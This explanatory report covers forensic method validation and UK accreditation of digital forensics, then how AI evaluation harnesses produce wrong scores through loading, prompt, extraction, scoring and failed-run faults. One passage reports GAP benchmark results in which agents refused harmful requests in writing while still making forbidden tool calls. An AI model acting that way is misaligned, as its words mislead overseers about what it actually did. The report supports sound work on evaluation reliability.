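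Data from real cases can supplement the scripted messages, and the Forensic Science Regulator considers it valuable in many areas. The laboratory needs permission from the police and prosecutors to use this data, and may find that its original result was wrong.

Suppose the method extracts 398 of the 400 messages correctly but cuts off the ends of the two longest. It has failed a mandatory criterion. After consulting the users, the laboratory could reconsider whether it needs messages of that length, have examiners read long messages on the phone, or change the method and validate it again. The manual check may be the most practical choice, since changing the method could have effects elsewhere. The laboratory would still need to show that examiners can recognise which messages to check.

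The validation report records the requirements, tests, results and limitations, and whether the laboratory fully approves, partly accepts or does not recommend the method. A statement of completion summarises the report in about two pages for people deciding whether to use the results. In the example, it should mention the long messages and the exclusion of deleted ones. Someone senior who is sufficiently independent of the testers approves the method. The Forensic Science Regulator does not accept a third party's statement in its place.

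Before using the method on live cases, the laboratory trains its staff and decides what routine checks to run. It also keeps the validation records and the scientific papers behind the method, including any that criticise it, for as long as someone might bring a legal challenge. The Forensic Science Regulator notes that these records would be much harder to reconstruct years later, particularly if the people who did the work had left.

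### Adopting a method validated elsewhere

Most methods are not entirely new, and a laboratory need not repeat validation that another has done well. Under international guidance for forensic laboratories, which the Forensic Science Regulator follows, it can instead review the existing validation records and then show that its own staff can perform the method. The laboratory needs its own written requirements to compare the records with, access to enough detail about the earlier validation, and a method that is the same as the validated one or demonstrably comparable.

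If a second laboratory wanted to adopt the phone method for cases that often involve deleted messages, it could rely on the first laboratory's results for messages that had not been deleted, but it would have to test the recovery of deleted ones itself. If the first laboratory refused to share its records, the second would have to validate the method as though it were new. Long use does not make up for missing validation data. The Forensic Science Regulator observes that many digital forensic methods have been used for some time with little or no such data available.

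Evidence gathered for one purpose may also be inadequate for another. In *Lundy v The Queen*, a New Zealand case, the Privy Council cautioned against assuming that established medical diagnostic techniques can be used in forensic work without modification or further verification, in a judgment the Forensic Science Regulator quotes.

A published NIST report can supply part of the evidence for a method. A laboratory that copied disks with EnCase 6.5 could have used NIST's results for the functions it relied on. It would have included the fault at the end of NTFS partitions in its risk assessment, and could have tested that condition on its own equipment or added a caveat to its reports.

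The Forensic Science Regulator regards NIST's tool test reports as very helpful but no replacement for validation. NIST tests a tool's functions against NIST's own specification. The laboratory has to validate a whole method against the needs of its own users, and that method might combine the tool with a write blocker, particular settings, an examiner and a manual check. A NIST report can't show whether the laboratory's staff follow the procedure. It may also cover an older version of the tool, or phone models that the laboratory never sees.

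### After a software update

A new version of a tool does not always require full revalidation, but the laboratory must record how it handled the change. It compares the changes with the original validation, assesses the risks and usually tests the affected parts. If the assessment or the tests show that the change is significant, the laboratory may need to validate the whole method again.

The Forensic Science Regulator warns that small changes can affect other steps. For example, an update to the phone tool might correct a fault with emoji but also start writing dates with the month first. If the laboratory uses its own script to sort messages by date, and the script expects the day first, it will read 3 April as 4 March. Testing only the emoji would miss this, so the person assessing the update needs to know what happens to the tool's output afterwards. Scripts of this kind need validation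 too, even if an examiner wrote them quickly.

Sometimes a laboratory can't wait, for example when an urgent case involves a phone that only the newest version of a tool supports. The laboratory may then work outside its accreditation, but it must tell the customer, and the court needs to know the validation status. The risk assessment may at least provide a new estimate of the uncertainty, so that the court can judge how much weight to give the findings.

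### Proficiency tests and the assessor

ISO defines proficiency testing as comparing laboratories that test the same or similar items, in order to evaluate them against criteria set in advance. To test the phone method, a provider could prepare a set of messages, send identical copies of the phone's data to 20 laboratories and ask each of them who arranged a meeting and when. The laboratories would use their normal procedures, and the provider would mark their answers. UKAS accredits both forensic laboratories and proficiency testing schemes, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisations that run the schemes.

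This resembles a known-answer test of a tool, but it also covers the examiner and the written report. A laboratory with a faultless extraction tool could fail because someone misread a time zone. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the software or the examiner was responsible, so the laboratory still has to find out. If the provider took the majority's answer as correct, a fault in a popular tool could also go unnoticed, because most participants would get the same wrong answer. The provider can avoid this by setting the correct answer from a log of the original messages. Staff may also take more care when they know they are being tested, and the Forensic Science Regulator suggests blind trials for methods that depend on interpretation or opinion. These trials should use situations that are not obvious and in which an examiner could realistically make a mistake.

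Since 2008, UKAS has accredited organisations that capture and preserve data from digital devices. A technical peer assessor, competent in the same field, judges a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 with the help of the Forensic Science Regulator's codes. The assessor's main job is to examine the laboratory's evidence that its methods are valid, not to validate them for the laboratory. According to the Regulator, an accreditation body is unlikely to be satisfied unless the laboratory's own competent staff produced that evidence at the site where they will use the method, after a documented review of any earlier validation.

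For the phone method, an assessor could pick the time-conversion risk from the risk assessment, find the step in the procedure that controls it, and look for the test that shows the control works. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends cross-referencing these documents. An assessor may also ask why the laboratory left something out. The laboratory may exclude deleted messages if its users don't need them, but it must be able to explain that decision and the technical basis for its acceptance criteria.

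## What happened when accreditation was required in England and Wales

In December 2011 Andy Rennison, then the Forensic Science Regulator, announced that all digital forensic work for the criminal courts of England and Wales would need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 by 2015. In the year to July 2025, only about a third of casework on digital storage devices complied with the Regulator's code, which requires this accreditation.

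### From a voluntary standard to a legal one

A few laboratories had sought accreditation before anyone required it. UKAS accredited laboratories for computer, phone, video and audio examinations between 2000 and 2004, according to its *Review of digital forensic laboratory applications for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025*, which it submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in January 2019. In August 2014 the Regulator extended the 2015 deadline to October 2017 for most kinds of digital work. UKAS understands that this was because laboratories had told the Regulator they would not be ready.

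Many laboratories missed that date too. They could carry on working but had to declare in every report that they did not comply, as Merriott explains in *ISO 17025 For Digital Forensics*. In *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*, Tully, Cohen and colleagues count 21 police forces with accreditation for at least one digital activity in July 2018 and 33 in April 2019. Most organisations had started with accreditation for copying disks. In April 2019, 43 were accredited for computer imaging, but only 19 for phones and 16 for analysing a computer's contents.

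The Regulator had no legal powers until the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 came into force in July 2022. A statutory code of practice took effect in October 2023, and a second version replaced it on 2 October 2025. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) acknowledges that many organisations did little about accreditation until the law required it. By July 2025 the Regulator had used the new powers several times to demand information but had not issued a compliance notice.

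To estimate compliance, the Regulator surveys organisations and weights their answers by the number of cases.

| Activity | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and analysing data from storage devices | 19% | 33% |
| Recovering CCTV footage | 22% | 59% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |
| Technical audio work | 9% | 2% |
| Human DNA analysis | Over 90% | 99.99% |

The improvement for storage devices may be smaller than it looks. The Regulator judged the whole activity by one part of it in 2023, but counted cases across all the parts in 2025. An interim survey for 2023–24 gave 37%. Some organisations counted devices instead of cases, and only 80 of the 136 on the survey platform replied. The video and audio figures are also hard to interpret because police can meet the CCTV and audio requirements by following a national framework instead of gaining accreditation. The Regulator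 thinks this alternative explains the fall for audio, since the survey recorded fewer providers as accredited.

The share of units reporting validated methods for storage devices fell from 83% in 2023 to 58% in 2025. The Regulator attributes the fall to the later surveys including more police units outside the main digital laboratories. If so, the 2023 figure left out many of the units least likely to have validated their methods.

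Compliance is also different from accuracy, because a laboratory with correct results but incomplete validation records counts as non-compliant. The DNA figure does show that forensic laboratories can meet the standard, but UKAS has accredited the traditional forensic disciplines since the late 1980s, so they had many years to reach it.

### What the assessors found

Tully and colleagues analysed findings from 61 first assessments of digital forensic units between 2015 and 2018. Gillian Tully was the Regulator at the time and one of her co-authors worked for UKAS, so they were judging their own policy. Their data is still much more detailed than the anecdotes both sides had relied on.

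UKAS raised 2,972 mandatory findings, which are departures from the standard that a laboratory must correct before it can be accredited. Assessments averaged 49 findings each, with a reported range of 11 to 136. Fourteen assessments ended with no offer of accreditation or with a restricted scope, and 56% required an extra visit.

Documents and records for the management system accounted for 17.6% of the mandatory findings, procedures without enough detail for 17.1%, and validation for 14.0%. Trivial omissions and serious faults are counted equally in these figures, so the anonymised examples are more informative. One laboratory produced its reports in an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, so a large dataset could lose much of its content. Another had accepted misleading CRC errors in two tests of a program, although the same errors in a real case might have meant lost evidence.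 At a third, someone had approved a validation log without noticing two "altered hash" errors in it.

A known-answer test would have exposed the Excel problem if the test data had more than 65,536 rows. In the other two examples, testing had already revealed a problem, but the laboratory passed the method anyway.

Laboratories had usually tested a tool instead of the whole method, and their tests often missed the most serious risks. At a later visit, assessors found that one unit's ten test phones did not represent the phones it received. Some laboratories found faults during validation but did not tell the examiners or change the procedure.

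UKAS says its assessors were often satisfied with the competence of the staff they watched, but the laboratories lacked evidence that their results were reliable. They typically pointed to training courses, years of experience and their use of commercial tools, for which no validation data was available. Most findings of this kind show that a laboratory could not demonstrate its reliability, not that its results were wrong.

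Laboratories improved against the standard. Tully and colleagues report an average of 20 mandatory findings per visit across 29 follow-up visits between September 2018 and April 2019, down from 49 at first assessments. Validation problems became less common, though several of the remaining ones involved software updates. In one case, staff copied a disk using updated software versions that nobody had tested. A larger share of findings than before involved staff departing from written procedures. The fall is encouraging, but assessors examine only a sample of a laboratory's work, and a first assessment and a follow-up visit may not sample it equally.

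Accreditation took an average of 19 months from application, although one organisation completed it in nine. UKAS says much of the delay arose because accreditation, including validation, was fairly new to the laboratories. Tully and colleagues add that demand was growing faster than capacity and that the work was spread across many separate organisations. In Forensic Focus' *Lessons Learned In Digital Forensics Standardization*, a practitioner complains that "Everyone seems to be going it alone", which leaves nowhere to go for help.

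The same examiners often had to validate methods and keep up with cases, and they have remained under pressure. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026) criticises the whole forensic system. In its summary of the report, the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences puts the digital backlog at more than 20,000 devices and says it had barely improved for years.

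### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Marshall and Paige (2018), in *Requirements in digital forensics method definition*, examined a small random selection of operating procedures, validation plans and validation records from two accredited laboratories. They also sent a questionnaire to toolmakers and received 14 replies, 12 of them from small providers.

None of the procedures contained an obvious technical requirement. They tended to define success as the software finishing without reporting an error. EnCase 6.5 would have met that criterion in the NIST test it failed.

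The requirements in the validation plans concerned the needs of the criminal justice system, the law, ethics and the format of the output. The records showed that laboratories had run the same process on other equipment and compared the results, or had checked that the process gave the expected result in a particular test case. Running the same program on a second computer may repeat its mistake. The second check is a known-answer test, but without technical requirements nobody can tell which other cases to include.

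Suppose a laboratory requires a browser-history tool to produce "results suitable for court". A tester can't check this requirement because it doesn't define a correct history. A technical requirement might be that the tool reports the right visit count for every page, including pages whose records have no visit-count field. The tester could then put both kinds of record in the test data and see whether the tool passes. If the requirement didn't mention missing fields, the tester might leave out the kind of record that CacheBack misread.

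Written requirements would also save work. ISO/IEC 27041, a guidance standard for digital investigation methods, allows a laboratory to use a toolmaker's test evidence as part of its own validation if the tool's requirements match the method's. If a method had seven technical requirements and the toolmaker had good evidence for four, the laboratory could concentrate on the other three. Marshall and Paige found this impossible because neither laboratories nor toolmakers supplied their requirements. When asked for theirs, small toolmakers often seemed not to understand the question, and one replied, "I'm my own customer". Most of the larger ones would not disclose their requirements, and some cited commercial secrecy.

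Marshall and Paige contrast this with the public accreditation records of 100 organisations outside forensics and medicine. Those organisations either state the range and tolerance of a measurement in standard units or follow a published standard, so an outsider can see what they claim to do. Errors can also be harder to notice in digital forensics. Someone using a spreadsheet usually knows what went in and may notice a wrong total, but a forensic examiner does not know what is on the device beforehand, so an incorrect result may look normal.

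They propose that technical working groups write common requirements for tasks such as disk imaging and publish them in international standards. They regard NIST's programme as a useful start, but object that it tests tools instead of whole methods and that NIST does not document how it validates its own requirements.

Two laboratories are too few to show how widespread the problem was. Tully and colleagues agreed that published requirements would help, but replied that a validation plan without technical requirements breaches the Regulator's codes and that UKAS normally raises a finding against such a plan. They could not tell whether the two laboratories had sought accreditation to those codes as well as to ISO/IEC 17025. Marshall (2022) maintained in a doctoral thesis that validation in England and Wales may be giving false assurance that tools and methods meet technical requirements.

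### Cost, pace and fit

Marshall and Paige thought ISO/IEC 17025 could work if laboratories wrote better requirements. Peter Sommer doubted in *Accrediting digital forensics* (2018) that it suited much of the field. He knew the practical problems of assessment because he had served on the Regulator's digital forensics group and been a lead assessor in an earlier British scheme for registering individual experts.

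Sommer accepts that the standard works well for tests on DNA, blood or paint, where senior scientists establish a method and technicians then repeat it many times. He compares a digital device to an entire crime scene. An examiner may have to explain how a file arrived, reconstruct a sequence of events and suggest what the user intended. Some examinations are one-offs, such as reading a chip removed from an unfamiliar device. Most examiners also use large software suites because they need them to finish cases in a reasonable time, but these suites have many functions and are harder to test than a single-purpose tool.

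Tully and colleagues reply that all forensic work needs competent staff, suitable methods and checks on results, and that laboratories can decide how to provide them. But they admit that UKAS had little experience accrediting complex interpretation. The later figures partly support Sommer, who expected the standard to work poorly beyond acquiring and preserving evidence. In 2025 no organisation held accreditation for specialist video analysis, although some held it for recovering footage.

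The pace of change is a more practical objection. Sommer notes that phone apps may change every two weeks. By the time someone has identified a new kind of trace, published a peer-reviewed article about it, and built and validated a tool, the app may store its data differently. He had warned in 2009 that strict rules could leave digital evidence a year or more behind the technology that criminals use.

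The Regulator answers that accreditation does not tie a laboratory to one version of its software. UKAS assesses how the laboratory handles updates, and the laboratory can then adopt new versions without waiting for another assessment. It may also use a new method before gaining accreditation for it, if it tells the customer. It still has to do the testing. The minutes of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group (DFSG) meeting* (2026) record a member's view that laboratories sometimes spend more effort on validation than the risk justifies. The group also discussed inconsistency between UKAS assessments.

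Small providers were particularly concerned about cost. In early 2017 Pat Beardmore, Geoff Fellows and Sommer surveyed UK practitioners about the accreditation requirement. Sommer reports that respondents put the cost at tens of thousands of pounds, and that many called it disproportionate when the authorities were cutting fees for casework. Merriott emphasises that 70.8% did not know the cost and that fewer than a quarter claimed a high or clear understanding of the standard. He suspects that fear of the unknown explains some of the opposition. But almost everyone who named a figure expected to pay at least £20,000, with 14% expecting to pay between £20,000 and £50,000 and 15% expecting to pay more.

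Tully and colleagues give UKAS's charges for an initial assessment as £4,200 to £16,500. The charges for two organisations of similar size and scope differed by as much as £8,700 because one needed extra visits and more review of its corrections. Good preparation therefore saves money, but these figures do not settle the dispute because they exclude the laboratory's own spending on validation, training and quality management. Tully and colleagues had no reliable estimate of that spending, which a small provider must spread over fewer cases. Merriott cites practitioners who said the requirement had forced experienced self-employed examiners out of business, though he does not say how many.

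Sommer instead proposes a "rather messy combination" of laboratory accreditation for acquisition and preservation, government-backed schemes for certifying individuals, and good-practice guidance that judges would apply to each case. Experts for the other side would continue to review the evidence. He points out that one accredited forensic company had recently faced allegations of data manipulation and another had collapsed financially, although neither case involved digital work. Tully and colleagues agree that accreditation can't prevent every error, and add that the standard was never meant to assess a company's finances.

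Sommer recognises that relying on expert review in court also has a weakness, because it requires enough competent experts and somebody still has to decide who they are. The Forensic Science Regulator now describes the independent review sector as fragile, dependent on sole traders and very small businesses, and often unable to get legal aid funding.

### Resistance among practitioners

Wilson‐Kovacs and Wyatt (2024) treat the dispute as about professional identity as well as technical fit in *The long journey of resistance toward acceptance*. They argue that social science can help explain the organisational and professional tensions that accreditation produced, and what accreditation means for digital specialists' role and position within forensic science.

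Gareth Davies, a lecturer and member of the Regulator's digital forensics group, suggests in Forensic Focus that examiners may see a validated method as an attempt to de-skill their job. Forensic Focus also reports that survey respondents complained of box-ticking and of checking other people's work when they could have been examining devices. Nearly 62% still wanted some formal means of standardisation, but only 7% agreed that ISO/IEC 17025 covered everything digital forensics needed, while a third disagreed.

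The Regulator responded that organisations can implement the requirements bureaucratically, but that the requirements themselves are not bureaucratic. Davies likewise blames managers for failing to prepare staff for the change. Neither reply is much help to an examiner whose laboratory has already adopted a cumbersome procedure.

Digital media investigators, who handle devices during police inquiries, had taken no significant steps towards the standards, according to The Justice Gap's account of Tully's final report as Regulator. Some forces kept these investigators apart from their digital forensic colleagues, and Tully presumed they did so to avoid adopting the standards.

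### Sharing the test data

Having every police force make its own test data would be wasteful, so the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), an agency of the Ministry of Defence, began developing ground truth datasets for different stages of a digital examination, along with support for validating methods on them. Forensic Focus reports that Dstl sent UK law enforcement agencies a list of forensic processes so that they could identify any that were missing and decide which processes needed attention first. Dstl gave priority to data for common techniques and planned to cover newer ones later.

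Dstl also worked on a national validation package for kiosks, the simplified machines that police officers without specialist training use to extract data from phones. Because those officers may know little about forensics, the kiosk has to be more dependable and therefore needs more validation. Sharing the validation work makes particular sense when many police stations use similar equipment in a fixed configuration.

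A laboratory with a shared dataset must still check that the data represents the devices it receives, or it could repeat the mistake of the unit with ten unsuitable test phones. Davies warns that an update to a phone, an app or a forensic tool can mix up senders and recipients or change timestamps. Someone must therefore keep adding current examples to the dataset. Tully and colleagues wanted a widely available collection for police and private laboratories, but found it difficult to decide what it should contain and how to distribute it.

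Forces can share validation results as well as data. By February 2026 the Regulator had changed the code to make centralised validation easier, but the specialist group still saw difficulties in passing on what a validation had revealed about a method's limits. Its members wanted clearer guidance on adopting another organisation's work. Sharing is also spreading to other disciplines, and the Forensic Capability Network's *Q3 2025/26 report* includes plans to supply police forces with ground truth data for comparing fingerprints.

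### Whether accreditation reduced errors

The figures from Tully and colleagues, UKAS and the Regulator's compliance surveys are counts of departures from a standard, accredited organisations or compliant cases. None of these sources compares the accuracy of the same laboratories before and after accreditation, or of accredited laboratories with others, so they do not show that accreditation reduced errors in casework.

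Counting reported mistakes would not solve the problem. The Regulator received 53 reports of quality problems in digital forensics between April 2012 and August 2019, and 54 in the year to July 2025. This need not mean that the work got worse, because the code requires laboratories to report serious problems, and Tully and colleagues observed that reports increased in every forensic discipline after quality standards arrived. Reported errors could therefore rise under an effective system even as the actual number fell.

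Forensic Focus cites an encouraging case from a report by the Regulator, in which standard methods and training at one organisation led to fewer requests from prosecutors for further work and fewer challenges from the defence. This is a single case, and fewer challenges could have other causes.

Testing against known answers has also revealed faulty work. In October 2023 the Regulator learned of unsatisfactory results from proficiency tests in which participants estimated a vehicle's speed from video. The investigation grew to include 48 police and commercial organisations, some of which stopped offering the service. The Regulator warned the courts about the risks in August 2024. These tests do not show whether accreditation would have prevented the problem.

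England and Wales brought a far larger share of their digital forensic laboratories into the accreditation system than the United States did. Lyle and colleagues estimate that the United States has 11,000 or more such laboratories, while 91 organisations accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, processed digital evidence. That is under 1%, although the estimate is rough and ANAB is not the only accreditation body. The larger share in England and Wales does not by itself establish that their results are more accurate.

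To compare accredited and unaccredited laboratories fairly, researchers would give them identical devices with known contents, disguised as ordinary cases, and count the mistakes in their reports. They would need to match the laboratories for size, staff experience and type of work, since a well-funded laboratory may find it easier both to gain accreditation and to get the right answer.

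## How evaluation harnesses produce wrong scores

Much of what is known about forensic tool faults comes from laboratories that deliberately searched for them, whereas faults in evaluation harnesses are known mainly from users' complaints, source code audits and investigations of suspicious scores.

Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 GitHub issues, which can be bug reports, feature requests or questions, posted about 57 harnesses up to January 2026. They removed those that did not concern running an evaluation and sorted the remaining 16,560 by the stage of the evaluation and the cause of the problem. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 377 by hand, and a language model labelled the rest. On the sample, the model's choice of cause matched the agreed human labels 89.3% of the time. The two researchers had at first agreed on the cause only 78% of the time, since one problem can have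 several causes.

The largest share of issues, 41.4%, arose when the harness was loading the model, the benchmark data or an LLM judge. Most issues did not involve a wrong score. Missing features accounted for 24.3% and poor documentation for 20.3%. Only 8.3%, or about 1,370 issues, were algorithmic errors, in which the code ran but gave an incorrect result. At the stage where the harness scores outputs and combines the scores, however, algorithmic errors made up 25.9% of issues, and another 22.5% came from missing validation, where the code accepted data it should have rejected.

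Complaints are a poor guide to silent faults. Users know immediately when they can't install a harness, but they have no reason to complain when it prints 71% instead of 74%. Zhao and colleagues also found that only five of the 57 harnesses (8.8%) could alert users when a score got worse between runs. Even those alerts would miss a fault present since the first run.

### Loading the questions and building the prompt

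Loading faults often come from an assumption that is true of most of the data but not all of it. Nearly every question in ARC, a set of school science questions, has four options, but Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that one has five. A programmer who looked at only the first hundred questions might assume that they all have four.

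A similar assumption caused a larger error in LM Eval, the harness that Biderman and colleagues develop. Its code for BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, relied on the answers meaning "unknown" being at fixed positions in a list. According to Zhao and colleagues, the harness misclassified more than 8,000 answers in a dataset with a different distribution of answers, without giving an error message.

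It is harder to say when a prompt is wrong. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC with two common styles of prompt. The first gives only the question, and the harness measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. The second lists the options and asks for a letter. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first style and 81.3% with the second, while Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with the first and 25.9% with the second. Neither style suits every model, and using either one is not a fault. A harness is at fault if it sends a prompt that differs from the one in its documentation, and a tester can check that without deciding which prompt is best.

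### Calling the model

LM Eval can run a model through different backends, the programs that load its weights and generate text. In one issue that Zhao and colleagues cite, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, through the vLLM backend and 0.070 through Hugging Face's. The second score was low enough that someone investigated. The backends split text into tokens and generated replies in incompatible ways.

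Scores can also be wrong when a prompt is longer than the model can take in. According to *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), LM Eval and lighteval, a harness from Hugging Face, both cut off the beginning of such a prompt, log a warning and score the answer as usual. The missing text might include the instructions or worked examples. Neither harness reports how many prompts it shortened, so a reader can't tell whether a model that answered incorrectly had received the whole prompt.

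### Finding the answer in the output

In 2023 people noticed that LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that ran the test.

| Program | How it decided which answer the model had chosen | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
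|---|---|---|---|
| Original code from UC Berkeley | Compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM, from Stanford | Took the text the model generated and compared it with the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| LM Eval, January 2023 version | Compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The prompts also differed slightly. If the word "Zygote" was the model's most probable reply, HELM marked the question wrong, while the original code ignored the word and compared only the four answer letters. LM Eval ranked Falcon above LLaMA, while HELM and the original code ranked LLaMA higher. LM Eval also gave some weaker models higher scores than the original code did, so it was not simply stricter.

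All three programs may have worked as their programmers intended. The problem was that people compared their MMLU scores as though the programs calculated them the same way. LM Eval's contributors soon changed its method to match the original, so this gap no longer exists.

Masters and colleagues give a more recent example with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. If a model hedges and never states a letter in the expected form, OpenAI's simple-evals finds no answer in the reply and gives it zero. Lighteval also marks it wrong. LM Eval would probably mark the same model correct, because here it compares the probabilities the model gives to the options instead of searching a written reply.

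Masters and colleagues worked this out from the code, and the effect on a whole benchmark may be small. When they applied different extraction rules to saved GPQA outputs, the score changed by only 1.0 point. But this test compared ways of reading the same saved text, which can't show what the score would have been if the harness had used probabilities instead.

### Scoring the answer

A scoring function can have the right name and the wrong formula. Zhao and colleagues describe one called mean_iou in Hugging Face's Evaluate library. It was meant to calculate intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well the area a model marks in an image matches the true area of an object. With TP for correctly marked pixels, FP for wrongly marked ones and FN for missed ones, the two formulas are:

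- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- What the function calculated = TP / (TP + FN)

The second formula is recall, which does not penalize a model for marking too many pixels. If an object covers 100 pixels and a model marks 300, including all of the right ones, its IoU is 0.33 but its recall is 1. The function's scores looked plausible, and the error went unnoticed until a user compared them with another implementation.

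Another bug gave LLaMA-3.1-8B scores near 1.0 on every summarisation task in LongBench, a benchmark of long documents. The measure, ROUGE-L, compares a summary with a reference text, and a score near 1.0 means the two are almost identical. A user found the bug by checking the results against a published paper. In COMET, a program that scores translations, two models used softmax even when users chose the sparsemax setting. The program gave no warning because sparsemax was a valid setting.

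A scorer may also examine the wrong part of the output. GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, labels an agent's text and tool calls separately. Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses with safe text (20.6%) included a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent had refused the request in writing. A safety score based on the text alone would count all 1,002 as successes.

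### Grading errors in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper, given its code and data. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's team first ran Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and it scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's December 2025 account, reports that they spent three days validating this result and that the score then rose to 95%.

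Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% because the scaffold changed, not because a fault was corrected. The scaffold is part of what an agent test measures, and no single scaffold was best for every model. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Still, anyone who took 42% as the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do was badly wrong.

The rise from 78% to 95% came from correcting errors, most of them in the scorer. To decide which answers to accept, the team had run each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run should fall. With three runs, the usual formula puts the limits about 4.97 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the runs gave 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84, the standard deviation would be 0.01 and the scorer would accept anything from about 0.78 to 0.88. But some papers' code gives exactly the same number every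 time, so the standard deviation and the width of the interval are both zero. In those cases, an agent got no credit if its answer differed in a distant decimal place because of how its computer rounded numbers.

Some other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation, and the scorer accepted only one. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed a ninth task because the code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

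The percentages on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, fit a set of 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had therefore failed ten before the corrections, and it failed two of the remaining 44 afterwards. Eight of its ten apparent failures were really problems with the benchmark. (One of the nine affected tasks had presumably counted as solved already.)

These errors had gone unnoticed because earlier agents were too weak to expose them. When the team built the benchmark, the best accuracy was around 20%. An agent at that level fails about 36 of the 45 tasks, so it seldom produces a correct answer for the scorer to reject, and a few mistaken zeros are hard to spot when most scores are zero. Opus 4.5 reached the end of nearly every task and often used a valid method that the team had not anticipated when writing the grading rules.

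The search for errors began with the failures of a strong model, so it could find correct answers that the scorer had rejected but not wrong answers that the scorer had accepted. The team mentions an error of the second kind in τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools to help customers, which counted empty responses as successful. The leaderboard gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, though the same corrections might have raised the scores of some other agents.

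### Failed runs

A run can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as a server outage. The harness must then try again, count a failure or leave the run out. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 repositories that people use to train or evaluate AI systems, and none of them showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven absorbed serious failures into the score, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and nine recorded them somewhere else. (These add up to 51 because simple-evals handles two groups of benchmarks differently.)

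Masters and colleagues traced what four programs would do if a task's container (its isolated environment) timed out during a SWE-bench test. The official harness would count a failure, giving 0 out of *N*. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent would omit the task from the submission, giving 0 out of *N* − 1. A training library called verifiers might try again and succeed, giving 1 out of *N*.

Whether a harness counts a missing submission as a failure or excludes it hardly matters for a single task, but the differences can add up. Two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified used the same version of GPT-4o with different scaffolds. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted nothing for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing submissions count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded.

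An LLM judge can fail too, by giving its verdict in a form the harness can't parse. OpenAI's Evals may turn such a verdict into the lowest available score. FastChat, which runs a chatbot benchmark called MT-Bench, drops it from the average. In simple-evals, an unparseable verdict on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, counts as "not attempted", and one of the reported accuracy figures covers only attempted questions. If the judge marks 40 answers right and 40 wrong and gives 20 unparseable verdicts, that figure would be 50%, even if all 20 of those answers were wrong and the true accuracy was 40%.

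The audit shows how these programs can handle failures, but not how often that handling has distorted published scores. Masters and colleagues also chose the repositories deliberately rather than at random, and were arguing for their own record format, the rollout card. But they cite exact lines of code in fixed versions, so readers can check each finding.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, report a worse fault in a harness they had built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research. The harness recorded every script failure as a success. Its evaluation code was in Python and its backend was in Go, and a default value in one language hid the verdict computed in the other. Their unit tests, which check small pieces of code, missed the mismatch, as did their integration tests, which check how the pieces work together, and an inspection of the output. They found it only by examining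 the database. Running a script written to fail and comparing the stored verdict with the expected one would have exposed the fault.

Evaluators can at least make clear how they treat failed runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can compromise simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved its hardest range "in every completed run". For GPT-6 Astra this meant 11 runs, because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra therefore solved the range in 100% of completed runs, or 92% of all 12. Leaving out the interrupted run seems reasonable because the model did not cause the problem, and readers can tell from the word "completed" that some runs may have been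 excluded.

### Combining the results

Biderman and colleagues explain that the correct MMLU score is an average over all the questions. Some people average the scores for the 57 subjects instead, which can change the result by several points because the subjects have different numbers of questions. In an exaggerated example, a model that gets 750 of 1,500 questions right in one subject and 90 of 100 in another scores 52.5% averaged over the questions, but 70% averaged over the two subjects.

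To find out how much such choices matter, Masters and colleagues took saved outputs from several benchmarks and changed only the reporting rule, their term for everything from grading an output to calculating the headline score.

| Benchmark | What they kept fixed | What they changed | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | Generated code | The program that ran the scoring | 0.6 |
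| GPQA | Generated answers | How to extract the answer | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (questions that require web research) | Predicted and reference answers | A rule-based scorer or an LLM judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Records of tool calls | Whether to check the final database or the calls themselves | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | Competition entries | What counts as a pass | 20.9 |

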